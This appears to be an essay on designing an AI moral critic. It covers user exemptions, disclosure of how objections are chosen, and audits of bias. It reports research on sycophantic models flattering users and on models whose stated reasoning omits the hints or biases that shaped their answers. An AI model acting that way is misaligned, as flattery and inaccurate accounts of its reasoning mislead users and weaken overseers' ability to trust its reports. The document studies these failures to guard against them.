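User control could make flattery worse. A model can infer from an exemption what the user doesn't want to hear, and from a request for gentle criticism how she wants to be treated. A sycophantic model might then spare related commitments as well, or start defending the exempted one. The user may like the result, and could easily take it as a sign that she chose the right settings. According to *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), even brief conversations with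 a flattering model left people surer that they were right, less willing to repair a conflict and more trusting of the model.

This is a prediction, since none of these experiments let people exempt commitments. Researchers could test it by giving a model the same list of commitments with and without one exemption, then comparing its objections to the remaining commitments. If the exemption made those objections fewer or weaker, the developer could have a model write objections to a third-person account of the user's views that doesn't mention any exemptions. A simple filter could then remove objections to the exempted commitments.

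A critic should drop an objection if the user answers it well. *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026) criticises tests that count every change in a model's answer as giving in, and treats flattery as part of a broader process by which models update their beliefs.

### Three exemptions

A Catholic father believes that marriage is for life. His daughter has divorced and is about to remarry, and he wants criticism of how he is treating her, but not of his belief about marriage. This seems reasonable. The belief is part of a faith he tries to live by, and he has probably heard the usual objections. The critic can still ask whether the belief requires him to miss the wedding, or whether he is equally strict with his divorced friends. But if the belief itself is the problem, his daughter will suffer much of the harm from leaving it unexamined. The critic should at least tell him that his conclusion depends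 on a belief it didn't examine.

Letting users exempt a commitment from criticism makes the problem Klincewicz raises more likely. For example, a landlord who despises an ethnic minority in his town might ask for criticism of how he runs his business but exempt his contempt. He charges a family from that minority the normal rent because he believes in dealing fairly with every tenant. A critic that looks for inconsistencies could point out that he treats these tenants with a respect he thinks they don't deserve. Since his contempt is off limits, he could resolve the inconsistency only by giving up his fairness.

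Lang's main reply to the worry about repugnant values is that co-reasoning will scrutinise them rigorously and many may not survive. The landlord's exemption prevents that scrutiny. His contempt may also be implicit, for instance in a question about how to screen tenants. *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (2025) describes a test of a similar situation, in which a user asks a question that rests on a stereotype and then tries to justify the stereotype over several turns, while researchers record when the model stops challenging it. A model that honoured the landlord's exemption would stop challenging his contempt before he had argued for it.

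These two cases show that exempting a commitment can mean either not examining it or taking it as given when testing the others. The critic can't help the father live by his belief unless it takes that belief as given. The landlord could reasonably decline to discuss his contempt, but the critic shouldn't use it as a premise against his better commitments, and it should still object when he asks for help acting on it.

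Someone has to decide which commitments get only the weaker protection. Lang suggests that developers could exclude values well outside what people currently consider open to discussion. In a slave-owning society, that rule would have protected contempt for enslaved people. Asking whether a commitment denies that some people's interests count would work better there, although disputes over abortion and animals show that people will disagree about whose interests count.

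Queloz proposes that personalisation shouldn't remove some civic burdens, and treating one's neighbours as equals seems a plausible example. Lang replies that an adviser which pushed such a view would no longer be personalised. This objection matters less for a moral critic, which can be useful without being fully personalised.

Finally, a woman agreed last month that doctors should turn off her husband's ventilator. She now wants help thinking about her elderly father's care, and she exempts the decision about her husband from critique. Her case for an exemption is the strongest of the three because she can't undo the decision, and criticism could hurt her badly while doing little good.

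It is also the hardest exemption to carry out. An objection to withdrawing treatment from her father may also apply to what she did for her husband, even if the critic never mentions him. The critic would have to check what each objection implies, and warn her when it can't discuss her father's care without coming close to the earlier decision. A model that responds to her distress might also tell her that she did the right thing. Her request not to criticise the decision isn't a request to approve it, and unexamined approval could influence what she decides for her father.

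### Between full control and none

A developer doesn't have to choose between unlimited exemptions and none at all. The designs below give the user some control, at different costs:

| Design | What it costs her in autonomy | What happens if she chooses nothing |
|---|---|---|
| She sets the order but exempts nothing | She has to face every objection eventually or stop using the critic | She gets the developer's order |
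| Exemptions expire after three months | She has to keep renewing the ones she wants | Nothing is exempt |
| The critic draws some targets at random, including exempted ones | It may raise something she asked it to avoid | The critic picks the remaining targets |
| The critic respects her exemptions and lists what it never examined | Almost nothing, since she can ignore the list | She still gets the list |

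Letting a user choose the order in which her commitments are examined can, in effect, let her exempt some of them. If she has twenty commitments and a conversation covers five, whatever she puts last won't come up until the fourth conversation, and she may never have a fourth. The critic could start each conversation where the last one ended, but then it would eventually reach the grieving woman's decision whether or not she was ready.

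Expiring exemptions suit her better. After three months, the critic could ask whether she wanted to keep the exemption, without raising any objection. The question might still upset her, so she should be able to set a longer period or tell it not to ask. The father could renew his exemption every time, though he would occasionally have to think about whether he still wanted it.

Choosing targets at random makes it harder for both the user and the developer to protect a favourite view. If each conversation draws one target at random from a list of twenty, an exempted commitment has a 5% chance of coming up in any one conversation and a 40% chance of coming up at least once in ten. Having an exempted commitment examined might do the landlord good, but even a 5% chance seems too high for the grieving woman. As with equal time, the developer keeps some influence by deciding how finely to divide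 the list.

Listing the commitments that the critic left unexamined respects the user's choices most, but it works only if the user reads the list and cares about it. A complete list could be very long and mostly irrelevant, so it would be more useful to name only the skipped commitments on which the user's conclusion depended. For example, a father whose conclusion depended on his belief in lifelong marriage would see one line about that belief.

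It is probably best to combine expiring exemptions with a short list of this kind, and to draw at random only from the commitments she has left open. The landlord's contempt would be an exception, since the critic shouldn't take it as given for even three months. These are guesses about how people would use the designs, and Liu, Moore and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial Moral Advisors*, predict that people's reactions to AI moral advisers will differ substantially from expectations. Developers should test these guesses with users before relying on them.

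### Users who choose nothing

Many users may never open the settings, so the developer's defaults will determine which of their commitments are examined. Suppose 90% of users keep the default and the other 10% split evenly over whether to exempt religious commitments. Exempting religion by default, rather than exempting nothing, would raise the share of users with religion exempted from 5% to 95%, even though users have the same control in both cases.

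The developer could remove the default by requiring everyone to choose before the first conversation, but new users don't yet know what the critic will say, and some will click anything to get past the screen. The order and wording of the options could also influence them. Starting with no exemptions and a random order seems better, as long as users can exempt something the moment it comes up. The grieving woman could then stop an objection as soon as she recognized what it was about, although she would have to see the start of it.

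For users without strong preferences, Lang suggests a default that limits the adviser's influence. At its most cautious, the adviser would use only formal text and factual claims, worded to bias the user as little as possible. This is sensible for an adviser that knows a lot about the user. But a critic limited to factual claims could hardly criticize, and the evidence on flattery suggests that models often soften their criticism without being asked. A better default would keep the tone calm, state each objection at full strength, and let users ask for gentler criticism.

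## Disclosure of how objections were chosen

Opposing critics, ensembles and user control all change which objections a user hears. Disclosure instead gives her information about the choice, so that she can allow for it. A developer could disclose five things:

- the pool of objections the critic considered
- the selection rule
- the objections it left out
- the weights of the different commitments or positions
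- who set the pool, the rule and the weights

Take the user with commitments to strangers, family and honesty. Her critic raised three objections, all to her view about family. A disclosure might read:

> This critic chose from 30 objections, ten to each of your three views. It raised three, all to your view that family comes first. It picks the objections that have most often led earlier users to change their minds, and it doesn't guarantee each view a share of the conversation. The 27 it left out include two that our reviewers rated as strong as any you heard: that your duty to strangers would leave you nearly as poor as the people you help, and that a ban on lying would stop you misleading a murderer about where his victim is hiding. Our product team wrote the objections and the rule for choosing among them in May 2026.

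Without this note, she could reasonably assume that the critic objected to her view on family because it was her weakest, and that it had checked the other two and found no problems. If each objection lowered her confidence by 20 points, as in the earlier illustration, she would now be at 20 on family and 80 on each of the others. The note doesn't give her better numbers, but she can see from it that the critic never tested the two views at 80, and she can ask for the missing objections before she gives up any of her views.

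The selection rule is the most useful item, because what she can infer from silence depends on it:

| Selection rule | What she can infer from silence about lying |
|---|---|
| Raise the strongest objections in the pool | The critic rated no objection to her view on lying above the three she heard |
| Raise the objections that most often change minds | People seldom give up that view when challenged, for good reasons or bad |
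| Draw objections at random | Nothing |
| Examine only the commitments the developer listed | Nothing about lying, but something about the developer |

Some rules also let her check the critic's behaviour. If the critic really drew three objections at random from her pool of 30, as it claimed, all three would concern the same commitment only about 9% of the time. Getting three such objections would therefore be a reason for suspicion, though one conversation can't prove much.

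### When the model explains its own choice

The easiest way to produce a disclosure is to ask the model why it chose an objection, but its explanation may not match what led to the choice. Researchers have studied this problem mostly through chain-of-thought reasoning, the step-by-step text that a model writes before it answers. They call the reasoning faithful if it mentions the factors that influenced the answer.

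Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, gave 12 open-weight models 498 multiple-choice questions and planted hints in the prompts. When a hint changed a model's answer, Young checked whether the reasoning acknowledged it. Acknowledgment rates ranged from 40% to 90% across the models. An earlier test by Chen and colleagues, which Young cites, found rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Rates also varied by type of hint. Young's models acknowledged only 54% of the hints that worked through sycophancy, so a critic that left a commitment unchallenged to please the user might well give some other reason.

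A keyword search found acknowledgements of the influence in about 87% of the reasoning but only 29% of the final answers, which are the part a user normally reads. Young suggests that the models recognise the influence and suppress it. They may instead leave it out because answers are shorter than reasoning, but the user misses it in both cases. The exact rates are uncertain, since three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave results up to 13 percentage points apart.

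Planted hints are artificial because the researcher already knows what to look for. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) searched for influences that nobody had planted. They gave seven models decisions about hiring, loans and university admissions, and had other models propose factors that might matter. They flagged a factor if it significantly changed the decisions but the models didn't cite it as a reason. The flagged factors included gender and race, which earlier researchers had identified, and new ones such as Spanish fluency and how formally an applicant wrote. A moral critic could likewise challenge family loyalty more often in users who write informally, while giving a sensible reason for each objection.

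*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites work suggesting that a model's written reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to do the task. It also cites evidence that models often keep writing reasoning long after they have settled on an answer. A model can probably pick an objection without written reasoning, which would make its stated reasons less reliable than the reasoning it writes for a hard mathematics problem.

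Developers can avoid part of the problem by taking the final choice away from the model. The model would list and score the objections, and a few lines of ordinary code would pick the three with the highest scores. The disclosed rule would then be accurate because the code applies it directly. Young describes a similar approach by Lyu and colleagues, who had models translate a question into a program and then ran the program, though this doesn't extend to open-ended reasoning. With a moral critic, the scores would be the weak point, because the code would show that the highest-scoring objections were chosen but not why the objections to family scored so highly.

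### Knowing about a bias and correcting for it

Even an accurate disclosure helps only if people adjust by roughly the right amount. The best-known evidence that they may not comes from Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*. They asked students to estimate the value of the coins in six jars, which held $18.16 on average. The estimators saw each jar for about ten seconds from about three feet away, and earned more for accurate estimates. They also received a suggestion from an adviser who had examined the jar closely. Some advisers earned more if the estimate was accurate, and others earned more if it was too high. In one version of the second arrangement, a bold note under the suggestion disclosed how the adviser earned money. Cain's dissertation, which has the same title, gives these averages:

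| | Adviser gains from accuracy | Adviser gains from high estimates, undisclosed | Adviser gains from high estimates, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's estimate | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Distance between the two | $3.61 | $5.17 | $7.64 |
| Estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings per jar | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

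Disclosure made the advice worse. Advisers raised their suggestions by another $4, while estimators moved only about $2.50 further away from those suggestions, a change that could be due to chance. Estimators made larger errors and seem to have earned less (p = 0.052). Cain and colleagues suggest that advisers may exaggerate to make up for the discount they expect, or may feel less guilty about misleading someone who has been warned.

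People tended to undervalue the jars, so inflated advice was sometimes closer to the truth. A second experiment, with 261 people and local house prices, avoided this problem. Advisers with no reason to exaggerate suggested about $204,000 on average. Those who gained from high estimates suggested $236,000 without disclosure and $255,000 with it.

Training could have a similar effect on an AI critic, even though the critic presumably doesn't feel guilt. If a developer rewards the critic for changing users' minds, and disclosure makes users more resistant, training will favour objections that overcome that resistance. The developer's staff may also feel freer to use a lopsided rule for choosing objections if they disclose it.

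People may fail to correct for a bias even when they know its direction. In another experiment that Cain describes, 112 students estimated quantities such as the US population after seeing a suggested figure that was 50% too high or too low. Some first read that the suggestion came from someone who wanted an artificially high answer, and others that the person wanted a low one. The high suggestions still produced higher answers, and the disclosures made no significant difference.

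Some laboratory experiments have found that disclosure works. Cain and Banker (2020) argue in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* that disclosure works best when the experiment makes it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying. Selective critique is far from that situation, because every objection may be sound.

### Labels and warnings on AI messages

Experiments with AI have mostly tested simpler disclosures. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, showed 1,601 Americans a message by GPT-4o supporting one of four policies, such as allowing colleges to pay student athletes. Some participants were told that an expert AI had written it, some that a human expert had, and the rest saw no label. The messages raised support by almost 10 points on a 100-point scale. Nearly 95% of those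 who saw the AI label believed it, yet their support rose about as much as it did among those who saw no label (a difference of 0.1 points, 95% confidence interval −1.7 to 2.0).

Other results vary. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes an experiment in which people found arguments significantly less persuasive when they were labeled as written by an AI rather than a human. An authorship label is a poor test of disclosing how objections were chosen, because someone who learns that an AI wrote a message still doesn't know which side it favors or what it left out.

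A warning about the direction of a bias can have a larger effect. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) recruited 2,144 Americans who disagreed with most academic economists about something, such as whether tax cuts pay for themselves. ChatGPT then argued against their view over three rounds. Without a warning, their agreement with the mistaken claim fell by 1.20 points on a 0-to-4 scale. A general warning that AI systems can be biased made no clear difference. A warning that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the opposing party reduced its persuasive effect by 23%, and a version that also included facts and a photo linking OpenAI's chief executive to that party reduced it by 28%.

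This shows that disclosure can make people resist persuasion, but not that it helps them correct for bias accurately. ChatGPT had instructions to stay truthful and was arguing for the economists' consensus, so by that standard the warning left people more mistaken. The warning also reduced persuasion whether or not the mistaken claim matched their own party's position, so people didn't limit their resistance to topics where the alleged bias would matter. Users of a moral critic might respond in the same way to a note that it leans against family loyalty, by dismissing its sound objections to family loyalty along with the biased ones.

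Dolan (2026), in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, reports another experiment, in which Williams-Ceci and colleagues had 1,097 people write short essays on the death penalty, fracking or one of two other topics. GPT-4 suggested phrases that leaned towards one side, and the writers' own views moved that way. The researchers warned some people about the bias before they started and others immediately afterwards, but neither warning visibly reduced the shift. The influence may have been hard to resist because it came through the participants' own writing, whereas people talking to ChatGPT could argue back. The two experiments also differed in their warnings, topics and measures, so this is only a guess.

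Knowing more about AI in general may slightly reduce a biased model's influence. Fisher, Pan and colleagues (2024) found in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* that partisan models moved people's opinions even against their own party, and that prior knowledge of AI was weakly associated with a smaller effect.

Participants in these experiments were never told what a critic had left out. Telling them may work better than a warning, because a missing objection gives them something to think about, whereas a warning leaves them to correct for an influence they can't measure. Researchers could test this by giving everyone the same three objections to putting family first. One group would get no disclosure, one would read that the critic had focused on family, and one would read one-sentence versions of the strongest objections to the other two commitments. A fourth group would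 hear an objection to each commitment in full. The best disclosure would bring people's views closest to those of the fourth group.

### Nobody will read all thirty

The sample disclosure names only two of the 27 objections that the critic left out. At 80 words each, all 27 would take about nine minutes to read, probably longer than the conversation. A model could also generate hundreds of objections to each commitment, many of them variants of each other.

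Summarizing the objections also means choosing which ones to mention, so the developer can steer the user with an accurate summary too. Suppose the developer names a weak objection to the user's view that she has a duty to strangers ("some charities waste money") and a strong one to her view on lying. She will come away thinking that her duty to strangers is fairly secure.

There are at least three ways to limit this, each with a drawback:

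- Giving only the number of omitted objections to each commitment leaves little room for choice, but the developer can raise a number by splitting one objection into four.
- Naming the strongest omitted objection to each commitment is the most informative, but someone has to rate them.
- Naming one omitted objection to each commitment at random is the hardest to rig, but it will often produce something trivial.

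Including the strongest objection in the summary seems best for the user, provided that the full list is one click away. Few users will open the list, but a journalist or a rival developer might, and one reader is enough to notice if the summaries repeatedly include the weakest objection to the same view.

Developers may also prefer vague disclosures that cover everything. Cain quotes one in which the broker Charles Schwab warned that the company, its staff or its consultants "may have or may have clients with positions in securities" that its research mentions. An investor can't use that to adjust for any particular recommendation. The equivalent for a moral critic would be a notice that its objections may be incomplete.

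### Checks that don't depend on the model's account

A developer can commit to a list of objections before the conversation starts by publishing it or giving a dated copy to someone independent. If ordinary code then draws from the list, outsiders can work out how often each objection should appear. However, prepared objections won't fit every user. A list about inheritance, for example, would probably miss the widow who rents the ground floor of the inherited house. If the model adapts the objections to the user's situation, it regains some influence, because it can make one vivid and another weak.

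Outside auditors could also inspect the logs, including the pool, the scores, the draw and the text that each user saw, to find patterns that no single user could detect. Suppose the critic claims to draw three objections per conversation at random from equal pools for three commitments, one of which is family. Over 1,000 conversations, about 1,000 of its 3,000 objections should concern family, and chance would rarely move that number by more than 50 or so. If the auditors counted 1,200, they could be confident that the draw wasn't random. Moral conversations are often private, so auditors might have to rely on volunteers or on conversations they staged themselves.

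Auditors can use staged conversations to run a mirrored-position test. They write two users who are identical except that they hold opposite views, such as "family comes first" and "family deserves no special priority". They present both to the critic many times and compare the number and severity of the objections each user gets. People from both sides of the question should rate severity. The test needs no explanation from the model. It could also reveal uneven compliance like the kind Adas and colleagues found on abortion.

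A mirrored test assumes that the two positions deserve equal criticism. A critic that objected as often and as forcefully to "slavery is wrong" as to "slavery is permissible" would pass the test despite creating a false balance. People disagree about how much criticism each of the two views about family deserves, so a gap shows that the critic treats them differently but doesn't show that this is unfair.

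This matters less if the developer has disclosed its weights. Suppose it says that users who support the death penalty will hear seven points against their view for every three that opponents hear against theirs. Auditors can run the mirrored test to see whether the ratio is about 7 to 3. They can check the disclosure this way without judging whether the weights are fair or taking a side on the death penalty. They could also change details that shouldn't matter, such as the user's spelling or name, and see whether the choice of objections changes, much like the search by Arcuschin and colleagues. Equal treatment is a much safer assumption for these details than for users' moral views.

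### Measuring over many prompts

A mirrored test with one pair of prompts could easily mislead, because small changes in wording can change what a model writes. Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *IssueBench*, deal with this by using a very large number of realistic prompts. They started with 1.77 million opening messages from real conversations with chatbots and extracted 212 political issues and 3,916 templates for writing requests. The templates keep the users' own wording, including mistakes, as in "write me a poeem about" followed by the issue. Each issue comes in three framings: neutral ("capitalism"), positive ("capitalism being good") and negative ("capitalism being bad"). This makes

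$$212 \times 3 \times 3{,}916 = 2{,}490{,}576$$

prompts. The team ran 1,000 of the templates on eight models, five times per prompt. Another model, Llama 3.1 70B, then classified every response on a five-step scale from entirely favourable to entirely unfavourable, or as a refusal. A model counted as having a stance on an issue if at least half of its responses fell into the same category.

With neutral prompts, every model had a consistent stance on at least 70% of the issues. GPT-4o-mini had one on 180 of the 212 issues, and 111 of those stances were clearly favourable or unfavourable, not neutral. The models were also very similar, so developers may not be able to remove a lean by combining several of them. All eight date from 2024 or earlier, and newer models may behave differently.

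GPT-4o-mini consistently wrote favourably on 167 issues when given the positive framing, and unfavourably on 197 when given the negative framing. Most of this difference of 30 could be due to 25 issues, such as domestic violence and white supremacy, on which Röttger and colleagues think a consistently negative stance may be right. Anyone who assumed that both framings deserved equal treatment could therefore mistake the difference for a lean towards criticism.

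The more favourably GPT-4o-mini wrote about an issue by default, the less often it wrote something purely negative when asked to (a correlation of −0.65 across issues). A critic built on such a model might therefore fail to fully criticise the commitments that the model favours.

IssueBench gives a model one issue at a time, but a version for moral critique should include several commitments in each prompt. Fifty commitments taken three at a time make 19,600 combinations, or nearly two million prompts with 100 templates, though a random sample would be enough. The order of the commitments should vary, in case the critic tends to attack whichever comes first. Some tests should run over several turns, because a critic can start by treating the commitments evenly and then keep returning to one of them.

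Researchers would also have to change the scoring to record which commitment each objection targets, how many objections each commitment receives and how severe they are. Targets should be fairly easy to classify, but severity would be harder. Two of the IssueBench researchers disagreed on only 14 of 500 responses when classifying their stance, and people are unlikely to agree that well on how much damage an objection does. Having a model rate severity would be cheaper, but the model might have the same bias as the critic and rate objections to the commitments it favours as mild. Researchers would need to compare its ratings with those of people who hold the commitment and people who reject it.
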